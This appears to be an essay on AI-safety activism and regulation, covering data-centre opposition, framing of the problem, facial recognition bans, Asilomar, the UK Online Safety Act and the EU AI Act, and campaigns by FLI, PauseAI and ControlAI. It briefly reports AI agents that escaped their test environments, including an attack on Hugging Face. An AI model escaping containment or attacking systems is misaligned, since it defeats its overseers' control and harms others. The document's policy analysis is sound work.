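The number of groups more than doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and then rose by about 1% in the second. The movement showed no sign of collapse after the record quarter, but its rapid growth had stopped. It may have reached most of the places where developers want to build. The first-quarter jump may also partly reflect a more thorough search for groups that already existed.

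These totals cannot show what happens to a group after it wins. A rise from 833 to 843 could mean that ten groups formed and none closed, or that 210 formed and 200 closed, in which case nearly a quarter of the groups would have disappeared in three months.

"Blocked or delayed" also covers two different outcomes. In the first report, projects worth $18 billion were blocked and projects worth $46 billion were delayed. Opponents of a delayed project still have a reason to keep meeting, so only the blocked projects, 28% of the total by value, can show what people do after they win.

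The available evidence is about how opposition to data centres spreads. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes local governments that restricted data centres before anyone proposed one there. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion project in a neighbouring Minnesota town. Harpersville, Alabama, paused development for six months after developers approached nearby communities. Independence County, Arkansas, paused it until 2031, citing its water supply.

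Campaigns have also moved beyond single sites. Legislators filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of a statewide ban. On one weekend in July, people held 142 protests in 42 states. Data Center Watch reports that statewide organisations and national advocacy groups are joining local residents. The movement seems to be gaining momentum rather than settling for its early wins, although the new participants may be different people from those who won them.

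The national groups, like the local ones, concentrate on energy, water, land use and household bills, so they are not yet building momentum towards rules on AI itself. Tom's Hardware reports that Virginia now makes large operators pay for transmission lines that only their data centres need. If bills stop rising, some residents may lose interest, as many Americans did once fallout was no longer in the news.

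Moratoria will soon provide a better test because most of them expire. Harpersville's ends in February 2027, Superior's in June 2027, and one in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, at the end of that year. Researchers could record who attends meetings, how much money each group has, and what it asks for, both now and after each moratorium expires. They could also ask members how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, which existing counts of groups and projects do not measure.

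### Why the outcomes differed

The landmine treaty gave campaigners more to do. Countries that joined had to clear their minefields and destroy their stocks, and they promised to help survivors. The campaign published a yearly report, partly funded by governments, on whether they were complying. The test-ban treaty gave citizens' groups no such role, since the superpowers could detect each other's explosions themselves. An AI law that requires public incident reports and regular reviews would give campaigners a reason to stay involved, whereas a simple ban on one kind of chatbot might not.

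SANE and the student groups also needed large numbers of volunteers, who could leave at any time to protest the Vietnam War. The landmine campaign relied more on paid staff at organisations that would have existed without it. AI campaigns include both kinds of group. A well-funded institute could continue after a narrow win, while a protest group with a few hundred active members could lose most of them to another cause within months.

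But much of the contrast comes from measuring different things. People judge the test ban by what happened to activism and public attention, and the landmine treaty by the treaties that followed. The test ban also looks like a success if judged by later treaties, since governments agreed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968 and the first limits on missiles in 1972, both during the years of apathy. The landmine campaign offers no evidence of momentum in mass concern.

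The two cases are also famous because of how they turned out. Little is written about groups that won a modest law and carried on at the same size, or that closed unnoticed. If most partial victories have little effect on the movements behind them, two dramatic examples will give the wrong impression. A fair sample would start from the wins, such as every state AI law passed in a given year, and follow all the groups that campaigned for them. It should also include groups whose bills failed, because movements shrink after defeats too.

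Comparing campaigns that narrowly won a vote with campaigns that narrowly lost could separate the effect of winning from other differences between places. A town where a data-centre restriction passes with 51% of the vote should resemble one where it fails with 49%, so if the winning group then loses more members than the losing group, the victory is a likely cause. Data Center Watch counts 17 ballot measures related to data centres that have advanced in the 2026 election cycle. Even if all 17 were close, they would be enough to detect only a very large effect, so adding close votes from later years would help.

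## How the stated problem shapes the remedy

The way a campaign states its problem affects what it gets when it wins, as well as who joins it. For example, residents who oppose a data centre over its water use take their complaint to a county board, which hears from water engineers and need not consider what the computers will do.

### Who acts, on what evidence, and until when

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon argued that people put up with many bad conditions and see one as a problem only when they think someone should do something about it. How they describe the problem then narrows the choice of remedy. One of his examples was public transport that disabled people could not use. A city that sees the problem as getting them from place to place can pay for taxis, but one that sees it as a denial of their civil rights has to put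 lifts in its underground stations, even if taxis would cost less.

E. E. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power" in *The Semisovereign People* (1960). He thought the outcome of a conflict depends on who gets involved, which depends on what the conflict is about. A company accused of selling a biased program can keep the argument among engineers by promising to fix it. If the complaint is that police use the program to watch everyone, the argument also involves courts, city councils and anyone who walks down the street.

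The table sets out what might follow from four ways of stating the problem behind the suicides linked to chatbots.

| Stated problem | Who acts | Evidence that counts | Solved when |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is a defective product | Courts, consumer regulators | Proof that the design caused the death | The maker pays or changes the design |
| Children can use unsuitable chatbots | A child-safety regulator | Surveys of children, tests of age checks | Age checks keep children out |
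| The chatbot encourages crimes | Police, an online-safety regulator | Records of conversations | It stops producing such content |
| Developers cannot control what they build | A body that inspects AI models | Tests of how models behave, reports of failures | Nobody yet knows how to show this |

Reliable age checks would resolve the complaint about children's access to AI, but they wouldn't help developers control their systems. Parents might still be just as worried about AI, but they would no longer have a hearing to attend or an official responsible for listening to them.

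### Facial recognition, from bias to surveillance

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one standard collection of test photographs and 86.2% of another, so the researchers built a more balanced one. The programs' highest error rate was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

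Police use facial recognition to identify people, which is a different task from guessing their gender. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that the gaps in error rates needed urgent attention if companies were to build fair, transparent and accountable products. If the problem is defined this way, the companies are responsible, error rates are the evidence, and smaller gaps are a sign of success.

The companies met much of this demand within months. Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Errors for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7% to 17% at IBM, from 34.5% to about 4% at the Chinese company Face++, and from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which *Gender Shades* had not tested, misclassified 31% and 22.5% of these women. Public criticism probably caused some of the improvement, though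 two companies make a small comparison group.

Other critics objected to the surveillance itself. In 2017, before *Gender Shades* appeared, the programmer Nabil Hassein argued that Black Americans had no reason to want police software to recognise them better. In May 2019, San Francisco's supervisors accepted both objections and voted to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. In the ordinance, they warned of racial injustice and of "continuous government monitoring", which more accurate software would make easier. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, passed bans that summer.

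Waging Nonviolence credits San Francisco's ban to activists who rallied around Robert Williams, a Black man wrongly arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. But Detroit police arrested Williams in January 2020, eight months after San Francisco's vote, and the public didn't learn of it until 24 June. Between 8 and 11 June, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM had already said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon had suspended police use of its program for a year, and Microsoft had refused to sell the technology to American police until Congress passed a law. The mistaken chronology makes the ban look like a response to one man's wrongful arrest, but civil liberties groups had won it partly with an argument about everyone's privacy.

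Accuracy was improving at the same time. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that the best facial recognition algorithm it tested failed in 0.2% of searches in 2018, compared with 4% in 2014. In December 2019 it reported on 189 algorithms, many of which produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference. In later tests, the leading algorithms missed few true matches in any group, although rates of false matches still varied.

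Virginia's legislature then used these tests to relax its rules. In 2021 it barred local police from using facial recognition without the legislature's permission. In 2022 it let them use programs that had found at least 98% of true matches in a NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. In this case, better accuracy addressed the complaint about bias, and the police could use the technology again.

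Similarly, after government tests of a British police search program found far more false matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones at one setting, the Home Office said in December 2025 that it had bought a better algorithm. It was also consulting on wider police use of facial recognition.

A facial recognition program's error rate can fall while surveillance grows, and a test of the error rate alone would miss that growth. Suppose police cameras scan 100,000 faces a day and wrongly flag one in 1,000, or 100 people. A better program wrongly flags one in 10,000, or 10 people. If that persuades the police to scan a million faces a day, they again flag 100 innocent people and watch ten times as many people as before.

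Better accuracy does not explain every reversal. New Orleans banned police use of facial recognition in 2020 and allowed it for violent crimes in 2022, mainly because murders had risen. Bans based on objections to surveillance have also been hard to enforce. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked other agencies to run searches for them, and in 2025 that New Orleans police had received live alerts from a private camera network. It is also unclear whether campaigners would have done better without the complaint about bias. San Francisco's supervisors might have been less willing to ban the technology if nobody had shown that it worked worst on Black women.

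Williams's own case also ended with a remedy for mistakes. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may not arrest someone on the basis of a facial recognition match alone, but they may still search for anyone's face. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act has banned the untargeted scraping of facial images since February 2025, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). That ban applies no matter how accurate a developer's program is.

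### What the Asilomar meeting left out

In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to discuss recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. The previous year, leading researchers had called for a pause in some experiments because they feared that altered bacteria could escape and cause disease. The participants agreed to replace the pause with precautions that increased with the estimated danger, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms. The precautions included using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines along these lines.

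The organisers left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The remaining problem was one that biologists could investigate by experiment and a funding agency could manage. The NIH relaxed its rules from the late 1970s, as evidence grew that the feared escapes were unlikely. But tests of weakened bacteria could not rule out governments building weapons. The Soviet Union joined the treaty against biological weapons within weeks of the meeting, while secretly building a weapons programme that would use the new genetics.

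Susan Wright, a historian of science, argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that the narrow definition served the biologists by turning a dispute about who should control genetic engineering, and for what purposes, into a technical question that they were best placed to answer. Benjamin Hurlbut, also a historian of science, similarly objected in 2015 that scientists had decided which questions were ready for public debate.

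Paul Berg, who led the organisers, defended the narrow agenda, arguing that participants had only a few days and could reach agreement on safety. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH's director during the controversy, also judged the guidelines favourably in his 2001 history of the period. Both men had an interest in the meeting's reputation, but the argument about agreement was reasonable, because a meeting that also tried to settle questions about weapons and human heredity might have produced no safety rules.

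Later events suggest that the narrow agenda delayed some of the wider debate but did not prevent it. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held public hearings, paused the riskier experiments for several months and asked a panel of residents to review them. In the 1980s, the NIH's advisory committee on recombinant DNA began reviewing proposals for human gene therapy, one of the subjects that Asilomar had avoided. It could do so because it already had experts and a procedure. Weapons were still left to the treaty, which had no inspectors.

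### Britain's Online Safety Act

British ministers published their first proposals on internet safety in October 2017. The next month Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, died after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm online. Her father's campaign did a great deal for the Online Safety Act, and histories of the Act often begin with her. The Act, which Parliament passed in October 2023, imposes duties of care on search engines and on services where users share content, and it requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to issue codes of practice.

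These categories left out some chatbots. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* explained in December 2025 that the Act did not cover chatbots that let people talk only to the bot, did not search several websites or databases, and could not generate pornography. ChatGPT had come out almost 11 months before the Act became law, so Parliament had time to include such services. But legislators had defined the problem as what people find and share on platforms, which did not include private conversations with a machine.

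The gap became embarrassing in January 2026, when people used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people. On 12 January, Ofcom opened an investigation into X, the social media platform that includes Grok (Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026)). In early February, Ofcom decided not to investigate xAI over the standalone Grok app. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, traces that decision to the Act's definitions of the services it covers.

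On 16 February the government promised to bring all chatbot providers under the Act's duties on illegal content (Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026)). On 18 March the House of Lords voted to make it a criminal offence to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, but the government preferred regulation (RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026)). The choice mattered because a regulator can ask a company to assess risks before anyone is hurt, whereas a prosecutor needs proof that someone has committed an offence.

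The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received royal assent on 29 April. According to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), it lets ministers amend any provision of the Online Safety Act by regulation to reduce the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate "priority offences". These are the crimes that platforms must do most to prevent. The power covers any internet service that can generate AI content. Ministers may use it to impose duties on providers, charge them fees and give Ofcom power to fine them.

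The same section forbids ministers to change the Online Safety Act's definition of "harm" as physical or psychological harm. Regulations could still plausibly cover some catastrophic misuse, such as a chatbot helping a terrorist make a biological weapon, because terrorism offences are among the priority offences. They would not obviously cover an AI system that escaped its developer's control without anyone using it to commit a crime. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026) points out that the new measures in this Act address only illegal conduct, so a chatbot can still give dangerous advice that breaks no law.

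The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, which became law the same day, partly fills that gap for children. It lets ministers require online services to restrict children's access or switch off particular features. Part 3 of the Act, *Online safety etc*, also requires Ofcom to provide research or advice when ministers ask for it. In July the government proposed mandatory breaks for under-18s who use chatbots and said it would consider banning chatbots that seriously endanger children (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *New social media curfews and crackdown on addictive features*).

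The Online Safety Act is therefore being extended to all chatbots, but the extension was not complete by late November 2026. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, which found that 81% of children aged 8 to 17 had used a chatbot in the past six months, still described the duties on illegal content as planned. Ministers had until 31 December to report their progress to Parliament or lay draft regulations. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026) promised the first regulations for a social media ban for under-16s by the end of the year, with the changes due in spring 2027.

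Most of this widening has served child safety. In September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told the House of Commons that Apple and Google had not done enough to stop children from sharing nude images, and promised another law to make them act (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). The next item of business that afternoon was headed "Artificial Superintelligence", and MPs dealt with it separately.

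### How the EU AI Act came to cover systemic risk

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about product safety and fundamental rights. The proposal sorted AI systems by their use and required companies to check high-risk ones, such as recruitment software and medical devices, before selling them. A model that could write a poem, a job advertisement or computer code had no single use, so it did not fit the scheme.

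In 2021 the Future of Life Institute and others urged legislators to cover such general-purpose models. That November, a draft from the governments' negotiators mentioned these models but largely exempted them. Governments moved towards imposing duties in 2022, and ChatGPT's release that November made leaving the models out much harder to defend. The final deal, in December 2023, gave general-purpose models their own chapter. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce those risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's explanatory recitals mention loss of human control and help with chemical and biological weapons. As at Asilomar, however, governments kept weapons separate, and the Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes.

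The AI Act shows that a law about specific harms can come to cover catastrophic risk. The most visible causes of the change were expert lobbying and a new product. The gateway hypothesis describes a different route, and there is no sign that citizens first worried about biased recruitment programs and then demanded rules on loss of control.

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had only 36 staff when those powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU's AI Office, which supervises the law, sent its first formal requests for information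 on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

In November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). This is weak oversight, but the 2021 proposal would not have required developers of general-purpose models to report such incidents.

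The late addition on systemic risk is in force, while much of the original law on safety and rights is not. An amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit and policing, to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as toys and medical devices to August 2028. Campaigners against bias could reasonably complain that legislators had put catastrophic risk first. A ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material took effect sooner, on 2 December 2026 (The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026)).

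### What allowed the laws to widen

Officials can extend their powers under both laws without replacing either law. British ministers added self-harm content to the list of priority offences by regulation in January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Online Safety Act (Priority Offences) (Amendment) Regulations 2025*), and the Commission can change the threshold for systemic risk as technology develops. A city ban on facial recognition has no similar mechanism. Legislators can keep or repeal the ban, but it does not require the police department to look for other dangers.

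Governments can also use open-ended powers to narrow a law. Tech Policy Press' *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* noted the breadth of the British power while Parliament was still debating it. In the final text, "amend" includes "repeal", and ministers may exempt particular kinds of AI service from the new duties. A government could therefore use the clause, which child-safety campaigners welcomed, to reduce the rules for AI companies.

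A standing regulator helps because somebody has a continuing reason to notice what the law misses, as research on policy feedback would predict. Ofcom described which chatbots it could not regulate, and ministers then sought powers to close the gap. Ofcom has also strengthened its rules on child abuse material and grooming, and the changes are due in early 2027 if Parliament approves them (CNA, *UK regulator orders tougher action on child abuse material*, 2026). At a meeting on 16 November, the EU's AI Office presented a review of AI capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research, which have little to do with toys or recruitment (Uuk, 2026, in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the Future of Life Institute publishes). NIST has tested facial recognition for years, but it measures accuracy and has no authority to decide whether police should use the technology.

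Timing mattered too, but so did the subject of the law being drafted. Kingdon used the term "policy window" for a short period when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political mood coincide. The Grok scandal broke while two suitable bills were already before Parliament, and ministers had their new powers 107 days after Ofcom opened its investigation. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, legislators were still about a year from settling the text of both the Online Safety Act and the AI Act. European legislators added general-purpose models to the AI Act, while the Online Safety Act, which was being written for online platforms, left out many standalone chatbots.

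The two laws are of interest because they widened, so they cannot show how often narrow laws do. They do suggest that a child-safety bill is more likely to lead to rules on catastrophic risk if its definition of harm extends beyond individual users, and if it provides for inspections and incident reports. A regulator could fully enforce a bill that only requires age checks without ever asking whether the developer can control the model.

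## How campaigns connect present harms to catastrophic risk

A child-safety law will include inspections and incident reports only if somebody asks for them. Groups that fear catastrophe have a reason to ask for these measures, but they need allies, and most potential allies care about AI because of their children, their jobs or a nearby data centre. Some campaigners start with these present harms and try to extend people's concern to catastrophic ones. Others think they should talk about extinction from the start.

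### Four ways to win over an audience

In 1986 the sociologist David Snow and three colleagues described how movements connect their view of a problem with the views of people they hope to recruit. They called this frame alignment and distinguished four kinds.

Frame bridging connects two compatible frames that people have not yet linked. The audience is already sympathetic, so organisers mainly need to reach it, often through another group's mailing list. In AI, one such argument is that a company that cannot stop its chatbot from encouraging a suicide will not be able to control a far more capable system. A parent can accept this without giving up any earlier belief.

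Frame amplification makes people's existing values or beliefs more vivid. Combs quotes one of the family advertisements from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which asks whether the next generation will "be able to think for themselves" and tells viewers that machines cannot raise children. Most parents already believed this, and the advertisement gives them a reason to connect the belief with AI regulation.

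In frame extension, a movement widens its message to include an issue that matters more to potential recruits than to its organisers. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, did this in March 2026 when he said that superintelligence "by definition, can replace every human job", as the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. FLI had campaigned against superintelligence partly because it might end humanity, but a worker can oppose it to protect their job without believing it poses that risk.

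Frame transformation is the hardest because people have to replace a view they already hold with one that contradicts it. Someone who thinks of runaway AI as a film plot must give up that idea before a warning about extinction makes sense to them.

Amplification and extension can fill a meeting with people who have never thought about catastrophic risk. Only bridging and transformation require people to believe something new about it. Snow and his co-author Robert Benford noted in a 2000 review that extension had often led to quarrels within movements over ideological purity, efficiency and territory.

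### The Engagious focus groups

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to use one script to lead people from present harms to catastrophic risk. Engagious, a research firm, held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants listen to a message and turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about each part. The first round took place on 28 and 29 July 2026 and the second on 13 and 20 August.

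The final script began with present problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, privacy and the feeling that AI is dehumanising. It then described an emerging problem, in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. It went on to the future dangers of people using AI to cause a catastrophe or control others, and of AI threatening humans by itself. It ended with government measures.

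In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of the Hugging Face attack and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

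This looks like frame transformation. It also fits the British finding that anger predicts action, because the story has a victim and a company to blame.

But Engagious changed more than the story. It also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had done poorly because users didn't think it applied to them, and replaced it with the more successful claim that AI dehumanises people. The second script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Admitting the resemblance may have made sceptics more receptive, whatever they thought of Hugging Face. In a focus group, one person's remark about a film can also influence the others.

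There was no control group, and Engagious does not give the number of participants. Focus groups usually have about ten people, so four groups would make about 40 in each round. With so few people, the second round could have been more receptive by chance.

Engagious expected that it would have to start with current worries to be credible on catastrophe. It never tested this, because present harms came first in both rounds. The Hugging Face incident might have worked just as well alone. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to hear about present harms, the incident, both or neither. Suppose that, compared with hearing neither, hearing only about present harms raised concern about catastrophe by 2 points, and hearing only about the incident raised it by 8. If hearing about both raised concern by 15 points, that would mean present harms made the incident more persuasive.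 A rise of 10 would mean the two effects added up, and a rise of 8 would mean present harms contributed nothing once people knew about the incident.

In the first round, people supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The second script proposed having the Department of Energy test AI systems, making AI companies report incidents, and requiring a way to shut AI down in a crisis. It also proposed tighter export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to legislate if Congress does not, and more local say over data centres. Several of these measures could reduce catastrophic risk.

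None of the six was a ban on superintelligence, which people who do not fear catastrophe might find harder to support. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that governments would enforce the rules competently. Some conservative men worried that American rules would not restrain China. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, which is close to what ControlAI wants, but their motive was rivalry with China.

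### What partners have endorsed

FLI's Pro-Human AI Declaration brought unions, churches and conservative broadcasters together with groups that fear extinction. The coalition drafted it in a series of workshops and agreed the final version in New Orleans in January 2026. Its organisational supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). Individual supporters include Steve Bannon, the conservative activist, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser.

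The Future of Life Institute describes signatories as agreeing only with "the spirit" of the 33 principles. By a generous count, eight of these concern catastrophic risk, though the text never uses the word "extinction". One would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely and strong public support for building it. Another opposes AI systems that can copy themselves, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Most of the other principles cover subjects such as monopolies, privacy, children, labelling and legal liability.

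The table compares this with the other campaigns.

| Campaign | Main demand | How it presents catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Lists possible human extinction among the concerns |
| FLI's family advertisements, February 2026 | "Regulate AI" | Not mentioned in the scripts Combs quotes |
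| London march, February 2026 | Chief executives should support a conditional pause | Some speakers warned of existential risk |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles, including the conditional prohibition | Mentions loss of control and catastrophic harm, but not extinction |
| ControlAI's statement for British lawmakers | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | Reports that experts and executives have warned of extinction |

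FLI therefore still demanded a prohibition when it worked with unions and churches, but left out the most alarming reason for it. The demand in the advertisements is much weaker, because almost any AI law would satisfy a viewer who wanted AI regulated.

Endorsers gave their own reasons for signing. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, cited the good of families and American workers, and accused Silicon Valley of trying to supplant the human person. FLI's own president, Anthony Aguirre, cited harmed children, lost jobs and the power of a few billionaires. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* notes that these new allies do not necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears.

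Some signatories may already be concerned about catastrophic risk. Bannon, Rice and the broadcaster Glenn Beck had previously signed the October 2025 statement, which mentioned extinction. There is less evidence for most of the organisations. Heat Initiative and Design It For Us, two of the three groups behind the creepy-chatbot video, appear on the Future of Life Institute's list of signatories. They may have come to see superintelligence as part of their cause, or they may have signed for the seven principles on children and human relationships. Their later behaviour would be better evidence than the signature. If a child-safety group raises superintelligence in its own testimony to legislators or emails to members, the frames have probably begun to merge.

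FLI also surveyed 1,004 likely voters on 19 and 20 February, asking them to choose between opposing statements about AI (Future of Life Institute). Hardin reports that 83% agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, and 77% agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI. Support for the two principles was similar, but agreement with the first, like answers to the AP-NORC question about human control, does not show whether people fear extinction.

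The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a later alliance of more than 50 organisations, has FLI on its steering committee. It describes its aim as AI that is "safe, democratized, and fair", and says companies are now deciding who owns people's memories and data and who captures the value that AI creates. That description does not mention superintelligence, so it may worry campaigners who fear dilution more than the declaration does. However, a coalition can have broad aims while its members pursue narrower ones elsewhere.

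### The march through King's Cross

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI and a new group called Pull the Plug led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI's invitation asked the heads of AI companies to support a "pause in principle" by saying publicly that they would pause if every other developer did so at the same time and independent auditors checked that everyone complied.

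PauseAI wants to stop the development of the most advanced AI, while Pull the Plug wants legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public would decide how companies develop AI. A former film story editor and a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion started Pull the Plug in late 2025, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told a crowd that people worried about safety, work, art and democracy had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down.

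Fournes was connecting people through a shared remedy. A pause would help both someone who fears extinction and an illustrator who fears for her income, so neither has to accept the other's reasons. This makes a coalition easier to form, but it also lets people march together without changing how concerned they are about catastrophe.

A reporter for Transformer found that the environment was one of the marchers' main topics. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, but the crowd also chanted about jobs, data and children. One speaker, who had won a class action against Apple, hardly mentioned AI.

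In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer recalls a passer-by asking about her biggest fears. She thought first of warfare, surveillance and systems too powerful to govern, but told him about data centres because they were easier to explain to a stranger. He turned out to be a lawyer worried about his own job. Both had a reason to oppose rapid AI development, but the conversation gave him little reason to share the fears she hadn't mentioned.

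Others disliked the mixture of present harms and catastrophic risk. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono objected that "doomer" rhetoric flattered the industry by presenting AI as enormously powerful. Some marchers who had come because they were worried about extinction complained that too many speakers simply attacked big technology companies.

The march was small, but much larger than a PauseAI protest of a few dozen people the previous summer. Transformer estimates 300 people at the march's peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. PauseAI (2026) reports more than 300. An Extinction Rebellion UK volunteer wrote of "thousands", which no other count supports. The groups probably drew more people by working together, though interest in AI had also grown since the summer.

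### The dispute over naming extinction

In a 1993 article, Benford described disputes of this kind in the American nuclear disarmament movement of the 1980s. Activists disagreed about what the problem was, what to do about it, and how to present it so that people would respond. He concluded that these disputes could drain a movement's energy and drive people away, but could also help groups divide the work.

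Some marchers disagree about the problem itself, namely whether AI is dangerously powerful or overrated. ControlAI and many other AI safety groups agree that advanced AI could kill everyone, and disagree mainly about how to present that risk.

Campaigners who prefer to start with present harms can cite the message rankings, in which extinction came last. They also argue that present and future harms both result from developers' poor control of their systems, so a campaign about chatbots is an honest introduction to the larger problem. Unions and churches bring members and political contacts that small AI safety groups lack. Rules that make companies meet many conditions before releasing a model could also slow the development of dangerous systems, even if allies demanded those conditions because of concerns about copyright. Pull the Plug's co-founder Frieda Lurken told Transformer that campaigners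 can talk about both kinds of harm without setting one against the other.

Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's strategy, makes the opposing case in *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*. He thinks the main obstacle is that most politicians have never heard that superintelligence could cause extinction. He expects them to need little persuasion once they know, because they want to stay alive too. Policy experts had told ControlAI that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and that it should concentrate on "current issues". Alfour thinks this advice kept politicians uninformed. He would consider practical compromises only after campaigners have informed every politician.

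Alfour also considers it dishonest for people who work on AI policy and believe in extinction risk not to make that belief clear. García Martínez, who briefs British politicians for ControlAI, gives a practical version of the same argument in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She warns that campaigners who change their message to suit each audience will lose people's trust when the inconsistency becomes obvious.

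ControlAI's past campaign against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of people, led one critic who knew the organisation to doubt its sincerity. In the discussion under Alfour's article, the critic called the campaign misleading and suspected that its real purpose was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading and defended its arguments about fraud and sexual abuse.

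This is only one critic, and the fear of lost trust applies differently to partners and the public. FLI's partners almost certainly knew its views, since it is famous for the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and Dawn's article about the declaration mentioned that letter. Someone who sees a family advertisement on television may not know FLI's views, but the AI industry's allies could easily tell them. Groups funded by technology companies already call AI safety campaigners "doomers". No published experiment appears to have tested how viewers would react to learning the sponsor's views. Researchers could show the advertisement to all participants, tell a random half that its sponsor also warns of extinction, and compare how much the two groups trust it.

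But García Martínez also says that sexualised deepfakes made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was adequate and want to understand AI better. Present harms may therefore have helped ControlAI get meetings, even though it discussed extinction in those meetings.

### ControlAI's record in Parliament

ControlAI began approaching British politicians in late 2024 without any contacts in Parliament. When it showed its statement to several MPs and their staff, they predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatures, according to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Of these, 93 came from Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 came from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

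This disproves the prediction by showing that a small organisation can get politicians from several parties to sign a text that mentions extinction. It also complicates the Engagious result, because the British statement relies on warnings from scientists and executives, and García Martínez noticed no large difference between parties. But politicians who agree to a briefing are a very different audience from American focus groups.

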